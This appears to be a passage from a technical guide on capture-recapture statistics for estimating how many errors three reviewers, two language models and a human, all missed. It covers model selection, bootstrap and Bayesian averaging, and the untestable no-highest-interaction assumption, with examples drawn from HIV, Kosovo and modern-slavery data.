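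*Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection* (Wesson, Jewell and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from HIV surveillance in Alameda County, California. With four lists, the independence model estimated 5,943 people with diagnosed HIV. As the analysts added interactions, AIC kept falling and the estimates eventually grew to 7,543, then 10,234, and finally about 11 billion. The last model had the lowest AIC of those reported. That figure is obviously wrong, but an estimate off by a factor of two could easily go unnoticed.

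### Intervals after selection

The usual interval is calculated as if the analyst had chosen the model before seeing the data. For the AB model in the example batch, it runs from about 805 to 858 total errors, which excludes the all-pairs model's estimate of 895. But the analyst chose the AB model because of these particular counts, and slightly different counts could have led to another choice. The standard error of 14 doesn't include this source of variation. By a rough calculation, the model with AB and BC would have a lower BIC than the model with AB alone in about a quarter of batches resampled from these counts.

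Silverman and colleagues correct for it with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated data collection by resampling the data. For the example batch, the software would draw 760 errors at random, with replacement, from the 760 that the reviewers found, so some errors would appear several times and others not at all. It would then build a new overlap table, fit all the candidate models again, select the one with the lowest BIC, and record its estimate. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how much the whole procedure varies, including the selection. The method adjusts the percentiles of the estimates for bias and skewness before using them as the ends of the interval.

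The interval can be much wider when each resample selects its own model than when the model stays fixed. Four lists from the Kosovo conflict record 4,400 deaths, and the model with the lowest BIC gives an estimate of about 10,400. Its 95% interval is 9,100 to 12,000 with the model fixed and 6,900 to 18,000 with reselection. Three lists name 123 Korean women whom the Japanese military forced into sexual exploitation in Indonesia. The estimate is 157, and reselection widens the interval from 131–248 to 128–349. In the data sets for which Silverman and colleagues counted how many resamples selected the original model again, only 15% to 38% did.

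Fitting every model in every resample takes a lot of computing. Five lists allow 6,893 models if the analyst also considers interactions among three and four lists. Silverman and colleagues found that refitting only the models with the lowest BIC on the original data gave nearly the same intervals. Ten models were enough for Kosovo and about 60 for the five-list British data on modern slavery. With three reviewers there are only eight models, so the analyst can refit all of them in every resample.

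Searching only some of the models is faster than fitting them all, but it can miss the model with the lowest BIC. For the same British data, a search that started from the independence model and moved to neighbouring models while BIC kept falling ended at an estimate of 12,262. Fitting every model found one with a lower BIC and an estimate of 25,311 (interval 11,168 to 56,052). Starting the search from several random models also found the second estimate. The original data had six lists, two of which the analysts later merged. On the six lists, the search from the independence model gave an estimate of 12,350, and random starts found no model with a lower BIC.

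Bootstrap intervals can still depend heavily on the p-value threshold used to select a model. Binette and Steorts varied this threshold in the stepwise procedure of Chan and colleagues, which also repeats the selection in every resample. For the British data, the recommended threshold of 0.02 gave an interval of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 potential victims, while a very slightly smaller threshold gave 10,000 to 30,000. The smaller threshold made the choice of model less stable from one resample to the next, even though a stricter threshold should lead to simpler models and narrower intervals. Binette and Steorts advise analysts to report estimates for a range of thresholds unless they have a strong reason to choose one.

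The bootstrap does not correct a bias that all the candidate models share, because every resample is drawn from the same observed errors and fitted with the same models. It also cannot produce a detection pattern that is absent from the data.

### Bayesian model averaging

An analyst can combine the estimates from all the models instead of selecting one, and give more weight to the models that the data support. Bayesian model averaging does this in four steps.

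The analyst first gives each model a prior probability, for example one eighth each. The analyst then calculates each model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts averaged over the model's possible parameter values, weighted by their prior plausibility. A model with many parameters spreads its probability over many possible tables, so its marginal likelihood is high only if the extra parameters improve the fit enough. To get each model's posterior weight, the analyst multiplies its prior probability by its marginal likelihood and divides by the sum of these products over all models. Finally, the analyst averages the models' distributions for the number of missed errors, using these weights.

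BIC offers a shortcut for the second step, because the marginal likelihood is roughly proportional to e to the power −BIC/2. With equal prior probabilities, the example batch gives these weights:

| Pairwise terms | BIC above the lowest | Weight | Estimated missed | Weight × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0 | 0.740 | 71 | 52.7 |
| AB and BC | 2.9 | 0.171 | 90 | 15.4 |
| AB and AC | 5.1 | 0.058 | 90 | 5.2 |
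| AB, AC and BC | 6.3 | 0.031 | 135 | 4.2 |
| The other four | 18 or more | below 0.001 | 35 to 40 | 0.0 |

The averaged estimate is about 78 missed errors, for a total of 838. The standard deviation of the mixture is about 21, compared with 14 for the AB model alone, because it also reflects how much the models' estimates differ. Treating each model's distribution as normal gives a 95% interval from roughly 45 to 129 missed errors. Most of the mixture's upper tail comes from the all-pairs model, despite that model's small weight.

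The prior probabilities matter when several models are plausible given the data. A team that expects every pair of reviewers to be dependent might give the all-pairs model half the prior probability and divide the other half equally among the other seven. The averaged estimate would then rise to about 87. Weights calculated from AIC in the same way would give about 111.

### Decomposable graphs and the dga package

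Binette and Steorts describe a version of model averaging that David Madigan and Jeremy York developed in the 1990s, which needs no approximation like BIC. Each model corresponds to a graph in which the points are reviewers and a line joins any two who may depend on each other. Two reviewers with no line between them are independent given the results of the rest. Madigan and York use only decomposable graphs, in which every loop of four or more points also has a line between two points that are not next to each other in the loop. For these graphs, the tables for groups of reviewers who are all joined to one another determine the probability of every detection pattern.

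The prior for these probabilities, called a hyper-Dirichlet prior, adds imaginary counts to each detection pattern. The R package dga, which implements the method, adds 1/2ᵏ to each pattern for k reviewers. With three reviewers, each of the eight patterns gets 1/8, so the prior has the same weight as one error. The package also gives every graph the same prior probability and makes the prior probability of a total N proportional to 1/N, so before seeing the data, a total between 1,000 and 2,000 is about as likely as one between 2,000 and 4,000.

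To analyse the example batch, the software would consider each possible total. For a total of 850, it would put 90 in the empty cell of the overlap table and calculate the probability of the completed table under each graph. If only A and B are joined, it combines a term for the four results of A and B with a term for C. If B is joined to both A and C, it multiplies a term for A and B by a term for B and C, then divides by a term for B, which the two pairs share. Each term has an exact formula. Multiplying by the prior probabilities and adding over the graphs gives the posterior probability of each total.

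With three reviewers, this family leaves out the all-pairs model. A graph with all three lines also allows the three-way interaction, so the method excludes it, and no other graph represents all three pairwise interactions. The software therefore averages over the other seven models, none of which estimates more than 90 missed errors in the example batch. Leaving the all-pairs model out of the BIC average lowers the estimate only from 78 to 76, because its weight was small. The omission would matter more in a batch three times as large, where the all-pairs model has the lowest BIC. The true number of missed errors would be 720, and the all-pairs model would estimate 405, while the remaining models would estimate at most 270.

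Binette and Steorts found that the priors can strongly affect both the estimate and the width of the interval for the British slavery data. The default imaginary counts correspond to each list having a 50% chance of including each person. Binette and Steorts tried lower chances, which seem more realistic for hidden victims. They also changed the prior probability of a line between two lists, which makes complex graphs more or less likely. They recommend reporting results for the whole range of plausible priors. An imaginary count of 1/8 will hardly affect a cell that holds 40 errors, but it can matter in a sparse table where many cells are zero or one.

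Other Bayesian methods cover a wider range of log-linear models, including the all-pairs model. Silverman and colleagues credit King and Brooks (2001) with pioneering this approach. Outside the decomposable family there is usually no exact formula, so a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler moves at random between models and parameter values, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Overstall and King (2014) provide such a sampler in the R package conting. The sampler has to run long enough to visit every plausible group of models. This matters for the British data, where an earlier Bayesian analysis of the five lists found two separate peaks in the posterior, much like the two competing estimates from the BIC searches.

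### Selection and averaging in simulations

Wesson and colleagues compared AIC model selection, dga and SparseMSE on simulated data with three lists and a true total of 1,000. They ran each of five scenarios 500 times. Each list caught between 20% and 35% of the population in the first four scenarios and far less in the last. Coverage is the share of runs in which the 95% interval contained the true total.

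| How the lists depend on each other | Lowest AIC for the correct model | dga: average estimate, coverage | SparseMSE: average estimate, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 66% of runs | 999, 96% | 1,000, 95% |
| First list raises the chance of the third | 74% | 1,000, 97% | 1,000, 33% |
| Three-way interaction | No correct model available | 775, 99.8% | 1,662, 95% |
| Half the population can't be on the first two lists | 74% | 1,011, 98% | 1,010, 99.6% |
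| Shared difficulty and low detection | 51% | 687, 0% | 741, 29% |

Selecting a model by AIC did little harm in the first, second and fourth scenarios. Wrongly selected models usually contained the right interaction plus an unnecessary one, which widened the interval but left the estimate about right.

Choosing the model with the lowest AIC failed badly in the third scenario. The first list included 20% of people and the second 25%. The third list's chance of including a person was 25%, rising to 70% for people on the first list but not the second and 90% for people on both. In 93% of runs, the model with the lowest AIC allowed the third list to depend on each of the others and treated those two as independent given the third. Its estimates averaged 9.7 billion. The formula for this model divides by the number of people on both of the first two lists but not the third, which is 5 on average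 and would be zero in three or four of the 500 runs. Those few runs probably account for the huge average. The model is also wrong in a typical run, since the expected counts give an estimate of about 1,350 missed people, three times the true 450. The all-pairs model gives about 1,740. A simpler model with only one interaction was close to the truth on average but had the lowest AIC in just 5% of runs.

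In the fifth scenario, half the population had a 2% to 3% chance of being on each of the first two lists and the other half had a 22% to 23% chance, while the third list included 6% of everyone. Only about 270 people were on any list, and one or two were on all three. The dga estimate was more than 300 too low on average, and its interval never contained the true total. With so little overlap, most of the weight probably went to simple models, which left out the dependence that arose because the same people were hard to find for both of the first two lists.

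Wesson and colleagues recommend using dga together with the sample coverage approach, which estimates the total from the share of finds that appear on more than one list, and advise against relying on an information criterion alone. When dga and the lowest-AIC model gave similar answers, the AIC model was generally accurate and its interval was slightly narrower. These results probably overstate how well the methods would work for reviewers, because in four of the five scenarios at least one list was independent of the other two, so a model with at most one interaction was correct. In the example batch, every reviewer depends on both of the others.

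### Keeping every interaction

Some statisticians would avoid selection altogether. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* recommends the saturated model, which contains every interaction except the highest-order one. With three reviewers, this is the all-pairs model. The paper argues that any estimate already depends on one assumption that the data cannot test, and that removing further terms adds assumptions about the observed counts. If one of these added assumptions is wrong, the bias can be arbitrarily large. The saturated model avoids this source of bias because it places no restriction on the observed counts.

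Fienberg argued the opposite in his 1972 paper, writing that it is "not a good practice simply to use the saturated model". He wanted the smallest model that fits adequately because fewer parameters mean a smaller variance, but he warned that too few would bias the estimate and could make its variance formula meaningless.

The saturated model can be much less precise. For the Kosovo deaths, it gives an estimate of 16,941 with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579, about twice as wide as the bootstrap interval that allows for model selection. The lower half of this interval adds little to what was already known from the 4,400 recorded deaths and the selected model. The same work suggests reducing the variance through regularisation, which shrinks uncertain interactions towards zero without removing them but introduces some bias.

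Extra terms do not reliably bring the estimate closer to the truth either. The all-pairs model gave too high an estimate in the third scenario of Wesson and colleagues and in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues where it averaged 8,053 against a true value of 5,000. In Alameda County, the most complex models gave the least plausible totals. Still, with a few reviewers and large counts in every cell, keeping all the pairwise terms seems well justified, because the loss of precision is moderate and a team that pairs two language models has good reason to expect dependence even if a test does not confirm it. With sparse counts, no single model is very reliable, and the team would do better to report the range of estimates.

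For the example batch, the model with every pairwise interaction gives the best and highest of the eight estimates, 135 missed errors, but this is still 105 too low. Averaging can't close the gap because a weighted average can't exceed the highest estimate in it. The averaged interval of 45 to 129 is wider than the AB model's because it includes the disagreement among the eight models. However, all eight set the three-way interaction to zero, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that this shared assumption is wrong.

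## The assumption that the highest-order interaction is absent

All eight pairwise models set the three-way interaction θABC to zero, an assumption that cannot be tested with the seven observed counts. Fienberg acknowledged this in his 1972 paper, quoted in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. He assumed that a model of the observed data also describes the unobserved cases, and wrote, "We have no way of checking this assumption."

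### Why the observed counts cannot test it

The likelihood, which is the probability of the data for given values of the unknowns, splits into two factors. Let N be the total number of errors, p₀ the share that all reviewers miss, and q₁₁₁, q₁₁₀ and so on the share of the found errors with each detection pattern. For the example batch, the factors are

- the probability that the reviewers find 760 errors, given N and p₀
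- the probability that 760 found errors divide into 200, 200, 80, 120, 40, 60 and 60, given the seven shares q.

The second factor uses all seven counts but doesn't involve N or p₀. It is highest when each q equals the observed proportion, such as 200/760 for errors that all three reviewers found, however many errors are missing. The first factor involves both N and p₀, but it has only one count, 760, to estimate them from. The expected number of errors found is 760 whether there are 895 errors with 15.1% missed or 1,000 errors with 24% missed.

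The first factor, the chance of finding exactly 760 errors, differs slightly between the two cases. It is about 3.7% with a total of 895 errors and 3.0% with a total of 1,000, because the number found varies more in the second case. It would be 100% if there were only 760 errors and the reviewers missed none. Whatever the seven counts are, this factor is highest when no errors are missed, so it gives no useful evidence about the number missed.

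The two possibilities look like this side by side:

| | Assumption holds | Example batch |
|---|---|---|
| Seven observed counts | 200, 200, 80, 120, 40, 60, 60 | The same |
| Missed by all | 135 | 240 |
| Total | 895 | 1,000 |
| Odds ratio of A and B among errors C found | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Odds ratio of A and B among errors C missed | 3.75 | 6.67 |
| ξ | 1 | 0.5625 |

With three reviewers, assuming that the three-way interaction is zero gives an estimate of the number of errors all three missed. The ratio ξ is this estimate divided by the true number, here 135 / 240, or about 0.56. Other values of ξ fit the observed counts just as well. If all three had missed 27 errors, ξ would be 5, and if they had missed 1,350, it would be 0.1.

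A larger batch does not help. Binette and Steorts prove that an estimate can approach the true total in ever larger batches only if some rule determines p₀ from the shares q. If both batches in the table grow a hundredfold, the reviewers find about 76,000 errors in each, in the same proportions, so any method gives about the same estimate for both. But the true totals are 89,500 and 100,000, so no method can be right about both. The rule linking p₀ to the shares is the identifying assumption, which in the all-pairs model is θABC = 0.

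Models that fit equally well can give an even wider range of totals on real data than they did on the simulated referral data. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed HIV cases that transfusion centres, testing centres and prisons in Iran recorded in 2016. The seven models that reproduce every count give totals from 2,600 to 41,922. The highest total comes from the all-pairs model, the only one of the seven that follows the usual convention of dropping the highest-order term first.

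### What it means for three reviewers

The assumption allows A and B to depend on each other to any degree, as long as their odds ratio is the same among the errors C found and the errors C missed. In the example batch, the odds ratio is 3.75 among C's finds and 6.67 among C's misses, and ξ is the first divided by the second, or 0.5625. The other two pairs give the same ξ, since each has an odds ratio of 1.5 among the third reviewer's finds and 2.67 among the third reviewer's misses.

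A team may find it easier to ask what share of the errors that A and B both missed C would find. Zhang and colleagues call this share ψ (psi). A and B found 700 errors between them, and C found 60 others, so

total = 700 + 60 / ψ.

C found 60 errors that A and B both missed, but the reviewers don't know how many such errors there are. The all-pairs model extrapolates from C's results on the errors that A or B found. C found 200 of the 400 that both found, which is odds of 1. C found 80 of the 200 that only A found and 40 of the 100 that only B found, which are both odds of 2/3. C's odds are therefore 2/3 as high when one of A and B missed an error as when both found it. Without a three-way interaction, they would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 as high when both missed it. C would then find 4 in every 13 of these errors, or 31%, and the total number of errors would be 895. In fact C found 60 and missed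 240, which is odds of 1/4, or 20%, so these errors are harder for C than the separate misses suggest.

A blind spot common to all three reviewers produces this pattern. Suppose a batch of 895 errors satisfies the assumption exactly. Adding 105 errors that none of the reviewers can recognise, such as code that is wrong for reasons its specification doesn't mention, gives the example batch. The seven observed counts stay the same, but the number of errors missed by all three reviewers rises from 135 to 240. The odds ratio of A and B among C's finds stays at 3.75, because C finds none of the added errors. Among C's misses it rises to 6.67, because A and B both miss all of the added errors.

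A partial blind spot has a similar effect. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 500 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 500 hard ones, and their detections are independent within each group of errors. Together they miss about 369 errors, but the all-pairs estimate is 144, so ξ is 0.39.

Obvious errors raise the estimate instead. If the example batch also contained 200 errors so glaring that all three reviewers found them, the count found by all three would double from 200 to 400. The product formula multiplies by this count, so the estimate would also double, from 135 to 270. The true number missed would still be 240, and ξ would be 1.125. A batch with many obvious errors can therefore give an overestimate even when the reviewers share a serious blind spot.

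### Four or more reviewers

A fourth reviewer, D, lets the team check part of the three-reviewer assumption. Among the errors D found, the team can count all eight patterns for A, B and C, including the errors that those three missed. It can compare the odds ratio of A and B among C's finds with their odds ratio among C's misses. It can't make this comparison among the errors D missed, because the errors that all four reviewers missed are uncounted. The all-pairs model for four reviewers, and any larger model without the four-way interaction, assumes that the ratio between the two odds ratios is the same whether D found the errors or missed them. With five reviewers, the untestable assumption would be that the five-way interaction is absent.

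Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, note that the assumption is harder to interpret with more than three lists. The four Kosovo lists illustrate the problem. Three came from interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association (ABA), Human Rights Watch (HRW) and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), and the fourth came from exhumation reports. The odds ratio of the ABA and HRW lists varies with the other two:

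| | On the OSCE list | Not on the OSCE list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exhumation reports | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Not in exhumation reports | 1.12 | Unknown | Unknown |

If the ratio in the second row is also 0.75, the missing odds ratio is 1.50, and about 12,540 deaths are on no list. It is hard to think of anything about refugee interviews and exhumations that would show whether the two ratios should be equal. The 0.75 is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.56, because some of the counts used to calculate it are as small as 18 and 27.

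*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* calls the assumption obscure in this case and expresses no confidence in the resulting total of 16,941 deaths. Assuming instead that the ABA and HRW lists are independent gives 9,691 deaths, and that model also fits the fifteen observed counts perfectly.

### How large the bias is

Binette and Steorts prove that in a large batch the relative bias of the estimated total is

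(estimated total − true total) / true total = p₀ × (ξ − 1).

For the example batch this is 0.24 × (0.5625 − 1) = −0.105, or 105 errors too few out of 1,000.

The proof compares the real batch with an imaginary one that has the same seven shares q but satisfies the assumption. In the imaginary batch, the odds that all reviewers miss an error are ξ times the real odds, or 0.5625 × 240/760 = 135/760. The method would give the correct total for the imaginary batch. The real batch yields the same data, so the method gives the same total for it.

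The theorem covers any method whose estimate approaches the true total as batches grow, whenever the highest-order interaction is zero. For three reviewers, the all-pairs model is one such method. The theorem does not cover the seven simpler models, because they also leave out pairwise interactions.

Since ξ can't be negative, the estimated total can fall short of the true total by at most the share p₀, in which case it equals the number of errors found. The estimated total has no upper limit. The relative error in the estimated number of missed errors is ξ − 1, or −44% in the example batch, and it doesn't depend on p₀.

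Papers use different sign conventions for the interaction term when the number of reviewers is even. Binette and Steorts define γ (gamma) so that e to the power γ equals ξ for any number of lists. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy use the ordinary log-linear coefficient, which has the opposite sign for two, four or six lists. For A and B alone, with an odds ratio of 6, the ordinary coefficient is +1.79 and γ is −1.79. Stating the result as ξ avoids the confusion, since a value below 1 always means that the estimate is too low. Binette and Steorts also print the wrong sign in their formula for deriving p₀ from the observed shares. As printed, the formula would give about 4,280 missed errors for the example batch instead of 135.

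### Errors of varying difficulty

Differences in difficulty lower the estimate from two equally capable reviewers, but with three or more, Binette and Steorts show that they can also raise it. Their main example is again a Beta model, in which all reviewers have the same chance of finding a given error and these chances follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The average detection probability is a / (a + b), and a larger a + b means that the errors differ less in difficulty. For three reviewers, their result simplifies to

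ξ = (1 − 1/(a + 1)²) / (1 − 1/(b + 1)²).

If a is smaller than b, average detection is below one half, ξ is below 1, and the estimate is too low. If a is larger than b, average detection is above one half and the estimate is too high. When a and b are equal, ξ is 1 however much the difficulty varies, because the effects of very hard and very easy errors cancel out.

Two batches of 990 errors show both directions:

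| | Beta(1, 8) | Beta(8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection probability | 11% | 89% |
| Found by all three | 6 | 720 |
| Found by each pair only | 16 | 72 |
| Found by each reviewer alone | 72 | 16 |
| Missed by all | 720 | 6 |
| Estimated missed | 547 | 8 |
| ξ | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| Relative bias of the total | −17.5% | +0.2% |

The positive bias hardly affects the estimated total in this model, because reviewers with such high detection rates miss few errors. The negative bias matters more, although an estimate from only two reviewers would have been worse on the first batch, at 44% too low.

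Binette and Steorts warn that outside the Beta model, average detection alone does not determine the direction of the bias. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding any of 900 errors, and another 100 errors are so obvious that everyone finds them. Average detection is 37%, well below one half, but the all-pairs model estimates about 1,579 missed errors when the true number is about 309. Removing the 100 obvious errors from the table before fitting the model would correct the estimate. In practice, a team could at least try excluding errors that a spell-checker or compiler would catch.

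Using more than three reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the bias much. Binette and Steorts compare two to six lists in the Beta model while keeping the share missed by every list at roughly three quarters. They find that adding a third list reduces the bias considerably, but that the differences between three and six lists are negligible. They report a bias of about −50% when a + b is about 5, which they consider a fairly low level of variation. With three lists, that level of variation corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12 in the detection probability.

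Their own formulas give a somewhat smaller bias at that point: −52% for two lists, −36% for three or four, and −39% for six. With three lists, the bias reaches −50% only when a + b is about 2.5. A total that is 36% too low is still a large error, and the observed counts would not reveal it.

The comparison holds the share missed by all lists fixed, so it assumes that each list finds less as the number of lists grows. A team that adds a reviewer as good as the others gains more than the comparison suggests. In the Beta(1, 8) batch, a fourth such reviewer reduces the bias from −17.5% to about −11%. These figures are only a rough guide for a team of two models and a human, because real reviewers differ in what they find hard and this version of the Beta model doesn't allow for that.

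### The case for the assumption and the objections

A 1995 working group on capture–recapture in epidemiology, which included Fienberg, defended the assumption. Binette and Steorts report that the group argued that assuming no highest-order interaction is more likely to be approximately correct than assuming no lower-order interactions.

Logic gives a good reason to prefer this assumption to the alternatives. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy point out that it is less strict than assuming two reviewers are independent given the results of the others, because such independence implies that the highest-order interaction is zero.

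The invented batches also support the working group's comparison. In the example batch, the pairwise terms θAB, θAC and θBC are 1.90, 0.98 and 0.98, and the three-way term θABC is −0.58. In the Beta(1, 8) batch, the pairwise terms are each 0.80 and the three-way term is −0.28. The three-way term is the smallest in absolute value in both batches, so setting it to zero causes less error than dropping a pairwise term.

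But even the smallest interaction can be too large to ignore. A θABC of −0.58 makes the estimate of missed errors 44% too low, and the −0.28 in the Beta batch makes it 24% too low. An analyst can use the working group's argument to choose among log-linear models, but not to conclude that the best of them is accurate. Binette and Steorts go further and call differences in difficulty incompatible with a zero highest-order interaction. This is slightly too strong, because their own model allows exceptions, such as three reviewers with a and b equal, but analysts rarely have reason to expect such an exact balance in real material.

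Zhang and colleagues object that the assumption comes from a mathematical convention, not from knowledge of how the sources work. In the Iranian data, the all-pairs estimate of 41,922 implies that the prisons recorded only 0.8% of the infected people whom the other two sources missed. An epidemiologist could judge whether 0.8% is plausible, but someone can choose the model for having the lowest AIC of the eight without ever considering that figure. The assumption can also make the estimate much too high, as it did in the simulated data with referrals.

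*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* rejects any default assumption. It recommends publishing no estimate if the analyst can't justify an assumption from what is known about the lists. With four or more reviewers, few teams could meet this standard for the highest-order interaction.

With three reviewers, the team can at least discuss the assumption in concrete terms. If the reviewers are two language models and a human, the assumption is that the language models are no more dependent on each other among the errors the human misses than among those the human finds. If some errors are nearly impossible for anyone to recognise from the material, this is probably false, and the estimate of 135 missed errors in the example batch should be treated as a low figure rather than a best guess. The main exception is a batch with many obvious errors, for which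 the log-linear model can give an estimate that is much too high.

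## Sensitivity analysis and other identifying assumptions

An analyst can't determine ξ from the observed counts, but can do a sensitivity analysis by calculating the estimate for several plausible values of ξ and reporting the whole range. A team can also replace the usual assumption with one that is easier to defend, or organise the review so that an assumption holds by design.

### Dividing the estimate by a range of ξ

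Since ξ is the all-pairs estimate divided by the true number missed by all, dividing that estimate by an assumed ξ gives the number missed for that value. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* shows that the same rule works for any number of reviewers if the model includes every interaction below the highest. For the example batch, the results are:

| ξ | Odds ratio of A and B among errors C missed | Share C found of the errors A and B both missed | Missed by all | Total, with 95% interval |
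|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 31% | 135 | 895 (813 to 977) |
| 0.8 | 4.69 | 26% | 169 | 929 (827 to 1,031) |
| 0.5625 | 6.67 | 20% | 240 | 1,000 (856 to 1,144) |
| 0.4 | 9.38 | 15% | 338 | 1,098 (897 to 1,298) |

Each interval is calculated as if ξ were known and covers only chance variation. A team that considers any ξ from 0.4 to 1 plausible should report 135 to 338 missed errors. With chance variation included, the true total could be between about 810 and 1,300.

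The share in the third column, ψ, is probably easier to discuss than ξ. A team might know enough about C's work to say that C finds between 15% and 30% of the errors that get past both models. Zhang and colleagues base their sensitivity analysis on ψ and plot the estimated total against it. They also consider an assumption that no log-linear model contains, that ratios of probabilities stay constant instead of odds ratios. C found 50% of the errors that both models found and 40% of those that only one found, so under this assumption C would find 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 32% of those that both missed. The estimate is then 128 missed errors instead of 135. The two assumptions give nearly the same estimate here, but the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

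The spread of estimates from different log-linear models is a poor substitute for a range of ξ, because there are gaps between the estimates. In the simulated referral data with 200,000 cases, Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 127 possible models gives a total between 310,000 and 860,000, although every total in that range fits the counts equally well. For four lists of HIV cases in the Italian region of Lazio, none of 32,767 models gives a ψ between 6% and 17%.

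### Planted errors and fully checked batches

A team can measure ξ on a set of errors if it knows how many of them no reviewer found. The most direct way to get such a set is to plant errors in the material, but a precise estimate requires a great many. The variance of the logarithm of ξ is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the eight counts, some of which are small. If the team planted 200 errors and the reviewers found them in the same proportions as in the example batch, the 95% interval for ξ would run from 0.15 to 2.1. With 1,000 planted errors, it would still run from 0.31 to 1.02.

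Planted errors give a more precise estimate if the team uses the share that every reviewer missed. If the reviewers all miss the same 48 of 200 planted errors, or 24%, the 760 natural errors they found imply a total of 760 / 0.76 = 1,000, with a range of about 930 to 1,080 from chance variation in the planted errors. This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, whereas using ξ requires only that the three-way interaction is the same for both kinds of error.

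Both may be false, because planted errors can be easier or harder than natural ones. Whoever plants an error knows what is wrong with it, so planted errors are unlikely to include errors that nobody can recognise from the material. The example batch is equivalent to 895 errors for which ξ is 1, plus 105 that no reviewer can recognise. If all the planted errors resembled the 895, the team would measure a ξ of 1 and keep its estimate of 135. The direct calculation would fail in the same way, giving a missed share of 15% and an estimated total of 895.

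Planted errors that are too subtle cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the natural batch also contains 200 glaring errors that everyone finds, which raises the all-pairs estimate to 270. If the team plants only subtler errors, it might measure a ξ of 0.5625 and report 270 / 0.5625 = 480 missed errors, twice the true number. Copying real errors from past work should make planted errors more realistic, but the team can copy only errors that someone eventually found.

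The team can estimate ξ without artificial errors by using earlier batches that it has checked in full, but a check that seems complete may still miss errors. Suppose a second round of careful checking on the example batch found 140 of the 240 errors that A, B and C had missed. The team would calculate a ξ of 135 / 140 = 0.96 and conclude that the usual assumption was nearly right. An incomplete check always overstates ξ, so the measured value is an upper limit, apart from chance variation. The value may also stop applying when a model, its instructions or the type of material changes.

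### Borrowing dependence from similar settings

Lum and Ball borrowed estimates of dependence from other countries to correct the official estimate of killings by police in the United States. The two U.S. lists, for 2003 to 2009 and 2011, shared 1,681 killings. Another 1,939 were only on the first list and 1,704 only on the second. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had assumed the lists were independent and estimated a total of 7,427.

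Lum and Ball had data on killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, with three to five lists for each country. They divided these data by region and period, dropped groups with fewer than 60 records or too many empty cells, and fitted the all-pairs model to each remaining group. They used each fitted table, including the estimated missing cell, to calculate the odds ratio for every pair of lists. They then fixed the odds ratio of the two American lists at each of these values in turn and estimated the total again.

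Most pairs of lists showed positive dependence, from 68% of pairs in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. The corrected American totals centred on about 10,000, whichever country supplied the odds ratios. This raises the share of killings on neither list from 28% to 47%. A total of 10,000 would leave 4,676 killings unrecorded, compared with 1,966 under independence, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4.

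The correction assumes that the American lists depend on each other about as much as lists in countries at war. Lum and Ball consider Colombia especially comparable because one of its lists came from the national police and another from media and non-governmental reports. The values agree across countries, which gives some support for using them, but they all came from the same kind of model. Zhang and colleagues object that even with three or more lists, the missing cell is unobserved, so the dependence between any two lists remains unclear.

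In the example batch, this problem can carry over to another team's estimate. The all-pairs model estimates that A and B both missed 60 + 135 = 195 errors, which gives them an odds ratio of 3.9 instead of the true 6. Another team with two similar judges and the same counts could use this ratio to adjust its Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 50 missed errors. It would get 50 × 3.9 = 195, which is much better than 50 but still well short of the true 300.

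Odds ratios from reviews of known errors don't have this problem, but they vary a lot. The four pairs of reviewers that Song and Dong tested had odds ratios from 1.3 to 17, which would turn an estimate of 50 missed errors into anything from 65 to 850. A borrowed value is therefore useful only if the reviewers, instructions and material are closely comparable.

### Assuming that two reviewers are independent

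Another option is to assume that two of the reviewers are marginally independent, meaning independent when the results of the others are ignored. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* traces the idea to Regal and Hook (1998), who had three lists of spina bifida cases in upstate New York. They found it more plausible that two of the lists were independent than that the three-way interaction was zero.

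Under this assumption, the estimated total is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the chosen pair. Errors found by the other reviewers reduce the number still missing but do not change the total. For A and C in the example batch, the total is 600 × 380 / 280 ≈ 814, which leaves 54 errors that every reviewer missed. For B and C, the total is about 792, which leaves 32. Both estimates are worse than the all-pairs estimate because both pairs are dependent.

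A third reviewer can sometimes disprove the assumption that two others are independent. For example, if A and B were independent, they would both have missed only 50 errors, but C finds 60 that they both missed. Leaving chance aside, the odds ratio between A and B must therefore be at least 60 / 50 = 1.2. The counts don't set an upper limit on this ratio.

Marginal independence is useful because people can debate whether it holds. With four or five reviewers, a team may know whether two of them had any contact, used similar methods or found the same things difficult, but it is unlikely to know anything about a ratio of odds ratios. The same paper therefore recommends considering this assumption when there are more than three lists, provided the analyst can justify the choice of pair.

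### Two estimates for Kosovo

The four Kosovo lists record 4,400 deaths between March and June 1999. The original analysis assumed no four-way interaction, which gives an estimated total of 16,941. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* instead assumes that the lists of the American Bar Association (ABA) and Human Rights Watch (HRW) are marginally independent. The ABA list has 1,528 deaths, the HRW list has 685, and 108 are on both, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108 ≈ 9,691.

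The case for independence rests on how the two organisations worked. According to an ABA report, no researchers made "overt efforts" to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to another project. Both organisations interviewed refugees in Albania, Macedonia and similar parts of Kosovo. About 10% of the ABA's interviews took place in the United States and Poland, and 3% of HRW's in Montenegro. There is also a reason for doubt. HRW chose where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely than others to reach the ABA too. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with positive dependence, where ξ is 1 divided by the odds ratio of the two lists:

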